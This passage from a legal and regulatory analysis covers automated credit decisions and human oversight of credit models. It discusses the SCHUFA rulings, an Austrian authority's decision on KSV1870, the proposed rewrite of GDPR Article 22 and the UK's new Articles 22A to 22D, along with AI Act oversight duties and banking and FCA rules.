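By SCHUFA's own figures, 83% of consumers stay in the same score class under the new model, 9% move up and 8% move down. About a quarter of the firms that used the industry scores had switched to the new model by March 2026, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they switch.

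SCHUFA has described its move towards transparency as voluntary, but Huertas reports that commentators thought the Court's rulings had made it effectively unavoidable. The new score largely removes the secrecy that OQ encountered, and a reviewer can see which entry lowered an applicant's total. However, the change does not take SCHUFA outside Article 22. Lender A would refuse the same share of low-scoring applicants whether the score had 12 inputs or 250, and if the lender draws strongly on the score, SCHUFA still needs an exception.

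### One refusal in Austria, two answers

The Austrian data protection authority applied the judgment to a credit bureau and an energy supplier that used its scores in September 2025. According to datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, a consumer had applied online for a contract with the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later, using a score from the bureau KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement in the rejection.

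The score was decisive, so the authority held that KSV1870 had itself made an automated decision. It found that no exception applied because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the scoring, and the consumer had not explicitly consented. The authority banned KSV1870 from calculating or passing on the consumer's scores for automated decisions without consent. The ban covers only this complainant, but the reasoning could apply to anyone in the same position.

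The authority was more lenient with the energy supplier. It agreed that the supplier's rejection of the consumer was automated but accepted that automation was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for telling the consumer too little. In principle, the supplier may therefore reject people automatically, but the bureau may not provide the score the supplier uses to do so unless the person consents.

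The result follows from who has a contract with whom, but the wording leaves KSV1870 some room to argue. Article 22(2)(a) refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which could conceivably mean the supplier even when the bureau relies on the exception. A court could adopt that reading, since a regulator's decision does not bind the courts. Until one does, bureaus that sell decisive scores in Austria have an obvious reason to have their customers collect explicit consent.

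The campaign group noyb, which started the Austrian complaints, has since turned to another bureau, CRIF. It coordinated requests from 2,440 people for their own data and found that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores. Each of these could raise the same question about how heavily the recipient relied on the score.

On 30 September 2025, the Hamburg authority in Germany fined a financial company €492,000 for poorly explaining its automated rejections of credit card applications. The company had answered applicants' questions with boilerplate. The fine did not penalise the automation itself. In February 2025, the CJEU had ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what an applicant can demand to know about the logic of an automated decision.

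### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity, which is separate from the Omnibus on AI. It has not yet passed, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

Under the proposed text, a firm could take a solely automated decision only where one of the three existing exceptions applies. The text would also change the contract exception so that, according to the European Commission, a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if the firm could have reached it by other means.

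The necessity requirement is currently an obstacle for lenders. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, and a bank with plenty of underwriters has such a method. The amendment would make the availability of underwriters irrelevant to the test. It would help credit bureaus less because, on the Austrian authority's reasoning, a bureau has no contract with the applicant.

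Industry supporters see the amendment as a useful clarification that would stop authorities from reading the rule too broadly. Online lenders have a reasonable case, since they might not offer a small loan if reviewing it costs more than the loan earns. The amendment would also bring the text closer to what the Austrian authority has already accepted for the energy supplier.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and loosens the test of necessity. The first change makes little logical difference, because banning decisions unless conditions are met allows the same decisions as permitting them only if those conditions are met. The wording can still matter in a dispute, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The objection about necessity is more serious,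 because an applicant could no longer argue that the lender should have used its existing staff, and would have to rely on asking for a review after the refusal.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, took a middle position in a joint opinion adopted on 10 February 2026. They wanted the text to remain a prohibition in principle, as the CJEU had interpreted it, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026). Stevens & Bolton, another law firm, reports that they supported clarifying the exceptions. In a press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for further work to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

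Member states have been less willing to change the rule. The Council of the EU, which represents their governments, circulated a first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, dated 20 February 2026. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the first compromise draft no longer included the Article 22 proposal.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies but mentions none to Article 22. This is consistent with the February draft, but a news summary is not conclusive. Firms that need certainty can check the Council's mandate, document 14756/26.

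The European Parliament had not yet agreed a position when White reported on 22 October, and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it does. The Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* states that its industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the file. The campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had tabled on the bill's GDPR and privacy parts for its *Ranking*. The Commission has continued to defend its approach. Duball's *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* quotes the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, as saying in November that simplification "does not mean deregulation".

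If the Commission's version were adopted, Lender A would have a firmer legal basis for refusing applicants automatically, but it would still owe them information and a human review on request.

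## When human involvement counts as meaningful under UK law

The UK has already gone further than the reform the EU is debating. Part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect on 5 February 2026. It replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after leaving the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D.

The old article, like its EU counterpart, prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applied. A lender no longer needs an exception for most of these decisions, but it must provide safeguards. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The lender still needs a lawful basis for using the applicant's data, but it can now rely on legitimate interests if it can show that it has a good reason to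 use the data and that the applicant's interests do not outweigh that reason.

In the EU, human involvement can therefore determine whether a lender may take the decision at all, but in the UK it mostly determines whether the applicant gets the safeguards in Article 22C. These include information about the decision and a right to human intervention.

### The test in Article 22A

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

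The Act does not define "meaningful", but its rules for the intelligence services help to interpret the word. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An underwriter who presses "accept" on every recommendation would have had that opportunity. Parliament used different words for lenders and most other organisations, which suggests that a person must actually take part in their decisions, not just have the chance to intervene.

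Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A credit score is a form of profiling, so this factor is relevant to almost every scored loan. The Act does not specify how much weight the factor carries. The ICO treats profiling as a reason for caution because it is often complex and reviewers may find its results hard to explain or challenge. On that reading, a lender needs stronger evidence of its underwriter's involvement when she relies mainly on a score than when she relies mainly on payslips.

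### What lenders still may not automate

Article 22B keeps a prohibition for special category data, which includes information about health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. Lenders seldom ask for such data, but a model that reads bank transactions can pick it up from payments to a clinic, a church or a union. If a significant decision rests even partly on special category data, the lender can fully automate it only in two situations:

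- The person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. On this wording, consent to the use of bank transactions is not enough if the model also uses a credit file.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and the processing also meets a condition of substantial public interest. An ordinary commercial loan may have difficulty meeting the public interest condition.

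Article 22B also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests". This lawful basis covers purposes approved in advance, such as preventing crime, and an organisation using it does not have to weigh the effect on people. A lender that automatically refuses suspected fraudsters therefore needs a different basis, which could be ordinary legitimate interests.

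Neither restriction applies if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, although the general rules on special category data still do.

### The ministers' power to redefine the test

Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations specifying that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular cases. Ministers could specify that an employee who sees only a score and a recommendation is not meaningfully involved, or that a brief check is enough. They can also specify which decisions have a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

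Ministers can add to the safeguards or make them more detailed, but they cannot use these regulations to amend Article 22C. They could still remove the safeguards from a whole class of loan refusals by declaring that a light form of review counts as meaningful human involvement. Such regulations would override the ICO's guidance, so a lender should check for them before relying on the guidance.

### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

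The ICO's draft lists criteria for meaningful involvement, and describes the list as non-exhaustive. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

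The reviewer should meet these criteria in every case before the lender applies the decision to the person. The lender should also record how the reviewer was involved.

The draft sets no minimum time per case, and any number would be hard to justify. Ten seconds is enough to see that an applicant is 17, while half an hour may be too short to assess a self-employed applicant with several bank accounts. Review time is still useful evidence. If the relevant data takes five minutes to read and the system's log shows that the reviewer spent eight seconds on the case, she cannot have read it.

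Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO added that reviewers need to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system.

Several common arrangements fail the test in the draft. If a lender spot-checks 50 of every 1,000 refusals, at least 950 remain solely automated. Designing the model does not count, because it happens long before the lender decides on any particular applicant. Typing an applicant's details into the system does not count either.

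Human review that begins only when a customer complains does not count as meaningful involvement in the original decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO concludes that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement. Spot checks and careful model design can prevent many bad decisions, but they do not change the legal status of each one.

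The ICO accepts that a person has made the decision when software merely applies a simple rule that the person chose, such as which payment cards a shop takes. It treats the decision as the system's when a lettings platform analyses people's rental history and payment behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease. A lender's cut-off is closer to the lettings example, even though a person chose it, because it is applied to a score that evaluates the applicant. A rule that nobody under 18 can borrow is probably more like the payment card example.

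### The status of the guidance and the code

The ICO's consultation on the draft ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026), a law firm's briefing from August, reported that the final version would follow that summer. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, with the same role and powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

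On 13 November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Nobody outside the regulator can know yet which parts of the draft will change. The previous guidance remains available, and the regulator will withdraw it only once the new text is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

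The draft is stricter than the old guidance in some respects. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the draft puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity, including training and qualifications. A lender with an older review procedure may have given its underwriters authority to override the model without teaching them how it works.

The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare the code, which must go to an independent panel and then to Parliament. Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect until 2027. Unlike the guidance, the code will have formal weight in disputes. Courts will have to take it into account where relevant, and the regulator will have to consider it in enforcement decisions. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on automated decisions is £17.5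 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

To inform the code, the regulator also sought evidence in October on how organisations that build or use AI agents handle automated decision-making, among other things, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers could eventually affect lenders that use an agent to gather an applicant's documents and draft the underwriter's conclusion.

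### Three ways to refuse a loan

Suppose a UK lender refuses 400 applicants a day because their scores are below its cut-off. It could let the software send the refusals, have an underwriter confirm each one in about 12 seconds, or give underwriters the time and authority to investigate.

| | Automatic refusal | Confirmation in seconds | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts before the refusal takes effect | No | Yes | Yes |
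| Person can change the outcome | No | On paper | Yes |
| Person considers the data behind the score | No | No | Yes, and can ask for more |
| Probable status | Solely automated | Solely automated | Meaningful human involvement |

The automatic refusals are clearly significant decisions made solely by automated means, but they are lawful if the lender has a lawful basis, complies with Article 22B and provides the safeguards.

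An underwriter who spends 12 seconds on each of the 400 refusals can confirm them all in 80 minutes. She acts at the right time, and the lender's policy may authorise her to approve any applicant. But she cannot read a credit file in 12 seconds, so she has no basis for using that authority. If the lender has to defend the arrangement, a log of her 400 clicks will not be evidence that she considered the files. A few of the refusals may be simple enough to review in 12 seconds, and the lender could try to show this for each of them.

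An underwriter who fully reviews an application can ask for payslips, phone the applicant about a missed payment and approve the loan against the model's recommendation. She may still refuse most of the 400, since most low scores will be broadly right. Her involvement is meaningful as long as she has read the relevant data and understands what the model can get wrong. A lender may have trouble training her to that standard if it buys its scores from a credit bureau that discloses little about its model.

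The lender whose underwriter confirms refusals in seconds is in the worst legal position of the three. It probably believes that having an underwriter takes it outside the rules on automated decisions, so it may never have set up the required safeguards. Without them, it breaks the law even though it pays for a reviewer, whereas a competitor complies if it automates openly and handles challenges properly.

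Many lenders will combine these methods. If the software refuses the 340 applicants with the lowest scores and sends the 60 nearest the cut-off for full review, only those 60 decisions have meaningful human involvement. The lender owes the other 340 applicants the safeguards, and it may find it simpler to offer the safeguards to everyone.

### A bureau's score in another firm's decision

A lender that automatically refuses applicants based on a bureau's score has to provide the safeguards. Arnold & Porter point out that the duty falls on the organisation that uses the output to make a decision, whoever built the tool. The CJEU held in SCHUFA that the bureau also makes a decision, but it is less clear whether this is true under UK law.

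The CJEU's December 2023 SCHUFA judgment does not bind UK courts. Under the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, they may have regard to CJEU decisions made after 31 December 2020 but need not follow them. The CJEU was also interpreting the old Article 22. The UK has kept some of that article's language, including "decision" and "based solely on automated processing", so a UK court could find the reasoning persuasive.

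The ICO's draft supports both sides, although its chapter on scope does not mention SCHUFA. The draft defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A bureau score fits that definition. Another chapter of the draft, *What is ADM?* (2026), gives producing a credit score as its example of automated decision-making that may involve machine learning.

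But the same chapter gives the example of an insurer that scores drivers from their social media posts and uses the scores to set premiums. The ICO describes the scoring as profiling and treats setting the premium as the automated decision. By analogy, the bureau's scoring is profiling and the lender makes the decision. The analogy is imperfect because the insurer does both, so the ICO had no need to consider a separate scorer.

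Whether the SCHUFA reasoning applies matters most when a lender's underwriters review applications carefully but still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Because a person is meaningfully involved in these decisions, the lender does not owe the applicant the Article 22C safeguards. The applicant would be entitled to safeguards only if the SCHUFA reasoning applied, and the credit bureau would have to provide them.

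If a court adopts that reasoning, the consequences for a bureau would be less severe in the UK than in the EU. The Austrian authority stopped KSV1870 from scoring a consumer for automated decisions because no exception applied. A UK bureau in the same position would not need an exception unless it used special category data. It could continue scoring on the basis of legitimate interests if it set up the safeguards.

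### What firms report about their own reviews

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, contains the best evidence on current UK practice. It draws on government surveys in which 1% of businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. Among businesses that had adopted AI, 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

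The two figures for finance are harder to use, and neither shows how many loan refusals are solely automated. The ICO repeats the Bank of England's finding that 55% of AI uses in financial firms involved automated decision-making in 2024, and adds that only 2% were fully autonomous. Elsewhere in the assessment, the ICO defines automated decision-making as decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but the two figures cannot both fit that definition. The 55% evidently includes systems that people supervise to some degree.

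The ICO's own work on recruitment gives reason to doubt its inference that truly automated decisions are rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it engaged with more than 30 employers, many of which described their tools as supporting human decisions, but Inside Privacy reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice. The employers took part voluntarily and none of the work concerned lending, but a bank's description of its underwriters' role could be just as unreliable. The 84% and 67% survey figures also rely on firms' descriptions of themselves.

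### Whether the reform weakens protection

Supporters of the reform can point out that a lender whose underwriters could do the work no longer has to argue that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract. Applicants get quicker answers, and a model applies the same criteria to everyone, which a firm can audit more easily than the decisions of 50 underwriters. The ICO says automation also helps small firms to expand, which could give borrowers more choice. Applicants keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, and Slaughter and May warn that the changes "aren't a green flag" for a more relaxed approach.

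The direct savings look small. The government expects the reform to save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice. The ICO estimates that 44,000 businesses use automated decision-making, so the average saving would be roughly £107 a year, slightly less than the £111 the ICO expects each organisation to spend on reading the new guidance. Any large benefit to lenders would have to come from automating more decisions.

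Critics can reply that the reform moves the burden from the lender to the applicant. Previously, the lender needed an exception to automate a decision. Now it can usually go ahead, and the applicant has to notice any problem and object. The ICO warns that people in precarious financial situations may be less able to understand or challenge automated decisions, and these people are especially likely to be refused credit. In its survey evidence, 91% of UK adults were concerned about computers making important decisions about them without human input.

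*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found UK protection against AI harms "patchy and confused" and called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Its summary covers AI regulation as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Articles 22A to 22D.

The critics are right about the burden, but applicants for ordinary loans probably lose little in practice. Lenders could already argue that automation was necessary for the contract, and applicants who wanted a review already had to ask for one. The change is greater for firms without a contract with the person, such as credit bureaus, and for decisions the customer never requested, such as a cut to a credit limit. The ministers' power to declare a review meaningful is a more serious risk, because it could remove the safeguards without any change in how the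 lender treats applicants.

Neither the old law nor the new one gives these safeguards to an applicant whom an underwriter refuses after a real review, even if the score largely shaped the underwriter's view. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, identifies the same gap for public authorities and argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation has a common law duty to inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. Private lenders have no such public law duty, so any obligation to check the model has to come from elsewhere, mainly financial regulation.

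## Setting up human oversight of a credit model

In the EU, the main obligation to check the model itself will come from the AI Act, whose oversight duties apply from 2 December 2027. Banks already have similar duties under banking law. Neither these rules nor UK financial regulation requires a person to review every loan application, so a lender must decide how its staff will supervise the model and be ready to justify that decision.

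### What the provider builds and what it leaves to the lender

Article 14 of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged, starts by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*). A committee's approval of a credit model before launch does not meet this requirement on its own.

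The provider can build oversight measures into the software where technically feasible, such as an override button. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having an underwriter phone any applicant whose income data is missing. It may use either kind or both, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

A bank that builds its own model does both jobs, but one that buys a model should check how the work is divided before it signs, because a vendor can save money by leaving most of it to customers. The bank can hire more underwriters later, but it may be unable to add an override function that the vendor left out.

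Article 14 does not require a person to confirm each output of a credit model. It does require this for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore seem to have left credit models out of this requirement deliberately.

### The five abilities on a lender's screen

Article 14 lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One person does not have to do all of them. Suppose a tree model scores an applicant for a €5,000 loan at 550, below the cut-off of 560. An underwriter sees this one file, an analyst watches a dashboard covering all applications, and the head of credit risk can suspend the model.

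The overseers must first understand what the model can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. The underwriter's screen could show her that the applicant opened his first bank account in the country three months ago, and that the training data included few such people. The analyst is better placed to notice malfunctions. If a bureau's data feed fails one morning and the software treats every blank as a zero, the refusal rate might jump from 20% to 35% by noon. The analyst would see that jump, while the underwriter would see only a few odd files.

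Underwriters who oversee the model must also remain aware of automation bias. A warning at the top of the screen would arguably be enough, since the EU AI Act requires only awareness. A more useful screen would hide the score until the underwriter has read the bank statements and recorded a provisional view. It would also require a written reason for every decision, since requiring one only for overrides would make it easier to agree with the model than to disagree.

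The non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, includes "forced error" among its awareness measures. A lender could apply this by adding a few invented applications with known mistakes to the underwriter's queue.

The lender controls many of the likely causes of automation bias, including workloads and bonuses, but Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier describe this division as asymmetric in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. For example, a provider can design a good screen but have no influence over a manager who expects 300 decisions a day.

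The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 550 means about 8 in 100 similar applicants default, compared with about 6 in 100 at the cut-off. An underwriter who sees those two figures knows this is a close case. If she sees only a red "high risk" label, she may think the applicant is likely to default, when about 92 in 100 people like him repay. The screen can also list the inputs that lowered the score most, although such lists have limits.

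Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. In lending, these could be three separate functions:

- The underwriter disregards the score when she decides the application without it.
- She overrides it when she replaces a recommended refusal with an approval.
- She reverses it when she withdraws a refusal that the lender has already sent.

If the software disables the "approve" button for applicants who score below the cut-off, the underwriter can do none of these things for them. The lender would need someone else who can do them and who actually looks at the files.

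Finally, somebody must be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The lender has to decide in advance what happens to applications that arrive while the model is stopped. Refusing them all would be simple but hardly safe for the applicants. The lender could hold them in a queue, switch to an older scorecard or pass them to underwriters, who would soon fall behind at a firm that normally automates most decisions. After its workshops on AI, ECB Banking Supervision reported that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for failures of their fraud-detection AI. Banks may be better prepared in credit scoring because many probably still have an older scorecard, but this is a guess.

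A provider could meet a checklist of all five abilities and still sell a system that people oversee badly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with empirical tests of oversight.

Checklists are easier to apply than empirical tests, but they may do little to reduce risk, which is the Act's aim. They could also keep growing to cover an overseer's specific skills or the longest time anyone should spend on the task without a break. An empirical test would instead measure how many errors underwriters catch in files with known errors.

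### The lender's duties as deployer

Article 26 covers the firm that uses the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the original 2024 text. The Omnibus amended many other provisions, so a lender should check the wording in the consolidated Act.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must give them the necessary support. The Omnibus softened the Act's general duty on how well staff understand AI, but the oversight duty is separate and more demanding. For an underwriter, competence would include knowing which applicants the model scores badly. Authority means she can approve a loan the model would refuse, and support would include enough time and someone to ask about a strange score. The deployer can still organise its own staff as it chooses, including how many underwriters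 it needs and where they sit in the firm.

The lender must also monitor the system. If the lender has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the supervisory authority without undue delay. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

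Providers must prepare their own monitoring plan. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) provides for Commission guidance on these plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for credit, since lenders commonly measure default over a year. A lender that deletes its logs after six months could not check what information the model and the underwriter had about a loan that defaulted in month ten. The automatic logs may record only the score, so to show that oversight took place, the lender needs its own record of what the underwriter opened, decided and wrote.

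If EU financial law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial firm, the firm fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with those governance rules, and it keeps the logs with the documentation that financial law requires. This avoids two parallel monitoring systems. But complying with the governance rules fulfils only the monitoring duty, so the firm must still assign oversight to competent people with authority. On a plain reading, it must also suspend a risky system and report serious incidents.

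Oversight is more awkward when a credit bureau runs the model and sells the score. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the bureau is then the deployer, so its staff oversee the model. They can correct a score, but they may never see the loan decision or be able to change it.

### A standard still in draft

Article 14 does not define "effectively" or "proportionate", and a European standard is supposed to specify what they mean. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

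CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, originally planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. AESIA's guide still cited that document in December 2025, but oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and took comments until 7 October.

The draft's contents list from DIN sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. It also covers how quickly an overseer must react, and overload. A clause on testing for automation bias appears to go further than the Act, which mentions only awareness of it.

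Because the standard includes retrospective review, checking a sample of last week's refusals could count towards Article 14. Those refusals would remain solely automated decisions under data protection law, so a lender could meet the oversight standard and still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The first edition may come quickly because CEN and CENELEC (2025) temporarily allowed themselves to skip the formal vote on an AI standard if the enquiry on its draft is positive. They would then deal with the comments in the next edition, so a weakness that a commenter pointed out this autumn could remain in the first edition. For now, a provider that follows the oversight draft gets no presumption of conformity.

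Two other documents may help in the meantime, though neither would give a lender the legal protection of a harmonised standard. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, have drafted guidance on human oversight, which DIN lists as *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), with comments open until February 2026. The Commission also planned guidelines during 2026 on the high-risk requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Cypriot organisation EOC's copy of the announcement.

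### Banking rules that already require human judgement

Since 2014, Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation has required many large EU banks to combine their credit models with human judgement and oversight. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital with their own models. These banks must look for errors that come from the model's weaknesses and take account of relevant information the model leaves out. They must also document how they combine its results with human judgement.

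These rules affect lending decisions because supervisors expect a bank to use the same ratings when approving credit. Article 172 of the same regulation requires the bank to record who overrode a rating and later analyse how those loans performed, including the results of each responsible person's overrides.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) has issued guidelines on the use of human judgement when banks build these models, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Human judgement in estimation of risk parameters* (2017). Banks should assess whether each input affects the estimated risk in a way that makes economic sense. For example, if a model improves people's scores as their missed payments increase, someone has to find out why. Banks should also justify their own judgements and analyse how these affect the model's performance.

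Banks should regularly compare a credit model's performance before and after staff overrides, according to *Human Judgement*, an entry in the Open Risk Manual, a risk management wiki. If overrides significantly reduce the model's predictive power, the bank should correct how staff apply them.

This could conflict with the AI Act. A bank that finds its underwriters' overrides make predictions worse has a reason to discourage them, but Article 14 requires that underwriters remain able to override the model. The bank can satisfy both rules by keeping the option and improving the training and criteria for overrides.

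Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination and monitoring, a bank that automates credit decisions should understand the model's data, assumptions and limitations, test its results against what borrowers later did, and have procedures to prevent bias. It should also have overrides, ways to refer a case to more senior staff, and quantitative limits, such as a maximum loan that the software can approve alone. The guidelines allow automated decisions, so a bank can comply without having an underwriter review every file.

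The EBA compared the AI Act with banking law in 2025 and concluded that banks might need some effort to integrate the two, but it saw no immediate need for new guidelines. That seems right for monitoring and documentation, where a bank can extend its existing processes. The purposes of oversight are harder to reconcile, because Article 174 exists mainly to stop banks from misjudging risk and holding too little capital, while Article 14 also protects fundamental rights. A model could predict a bank's total losses accurately and still treat one group of applicants unfairly, so validators who test only for accuracy would miss a problem that matters under the AI Act.

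Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said the authority had been meeting national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI (Insurance Journal, *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, May 2026). She was also concerned about oversight of repetitive middle- and back-office tasks, where banks hope to cut staff.

### Oversight in the UK without an Article 14

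UK law doesn't list the abilities an overseer must have, so a lender has to work out how to set up oversight from rules about models, managers and customers.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out model risk principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. The principles have applied since May 2024 to banks and building societies with permission to use their own capital models, and they cover all the models these firms use, including those for lending. Firms should keep an inventory of their models and grade them by risk, taking into account how hard an AI model is to explain. People independent of the developers should validate each model, and firms should restrict or adjust any with known weaknesses.

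SS1/23 also covers models bought from vendors. The bank should make sure that a vendor's model has been validated to the bank's own standard and check how it performs on the bank's own customers. This gives a UK bank a reason to press a credit bureau that discloses little for information, although the bureau has no duty to provide it. The principles do not bind the many consumer lenders that are not banks.

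The UK kept a version of Article 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation after it left the EU, so UK banks' capital models still need human judgement. Neither Article 174 nor the PRA's SS1/23 requires an underwriter to look at each consumer loan.

The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business. They must take reasonable steps to prevent regulatory breaches, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains. Under SS1/23, a bank should also make one of these managers accountable for its model risk framework. If a lender's model broke the lending rules for a year, the responsible manager would need to show what she had asked for and done. Monthly figures on refusals and defaults, with notes of her questions and the changes that followed, would help her much more than a policy document stating that humans remain in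 control.

Under the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Lenders must analyse results across their customers to monitor those outcomes and find out whether some groups do worse than others. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* notes that the Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay unchanged for now. In *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*, the consultancy Grant Thornton recommends that firms state precisely which decisions AI makes, which ones people make, and who is accountable.

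The FCA's affordability rules require a firm to make a reasonable assessment, before lending, of both the risk that the borrower will not repay and the risk to the borrower. A credit model may never measure the second risk, because a person who repays by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere counts as a success in the model's training data. The person overseeing the model therefore has to check more than defaults, for example how many borrowers soon take out other expensive loans or ask for help. The rules allow automated assessments, but the lender must review whether its procedures work.

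The FCA's main statement on AI in 2026 was the Mills Review of retail financial services, launched in January and published in July. It proposed no new AI rulebook. The FCA planned to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in the year, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

The Mills Review found the Senior Managers Regime robust where AI supports human decisions, but less clearly so where systems are more autonomous. It recommended that the FCA clarify how the regime and the Consumer Duty apply when decisions are spread across several systems. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that firms in that situation should demonstrate outcomes through continuous monitoring instead of validation at a single point. This advice also suits conventional credit models,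 though they are much simpler, because a model that passed validation in 2024 can perform badly once interest rates or applicants change.

### Three ways to arrange the reviewers

A lender can have people review every case, review only borderline cases and refusals, or supervise the model as a whole. The table compares what each arrangement achieves on its own.

| Duty | Every case | Borderline cases and refusals | Whole model |
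|---|---|---|---|
| Override a single output (AI Act, Article 14) | Yes | For referred cases | Only if staff can open single cases |
| Monitor and stop the model (AI Act; SS1/23) | No | No | Yes |
| Keep decisions from being solely automated (EU and UK data protection law) | Yes, if the review is meaningful | For referred cases, if the review is meaningful | No |
| Use information the model lacked (Article 174) | Yes | For referred cases | No |
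| Compare outcomes between groups (Consumer Duty) | No | No | Yes |

Every lender with a high-risk or heavily used model needs to supervise the model as a whole, because neither kind of case review can replace that supervision. It then has to decide how much case review to add.

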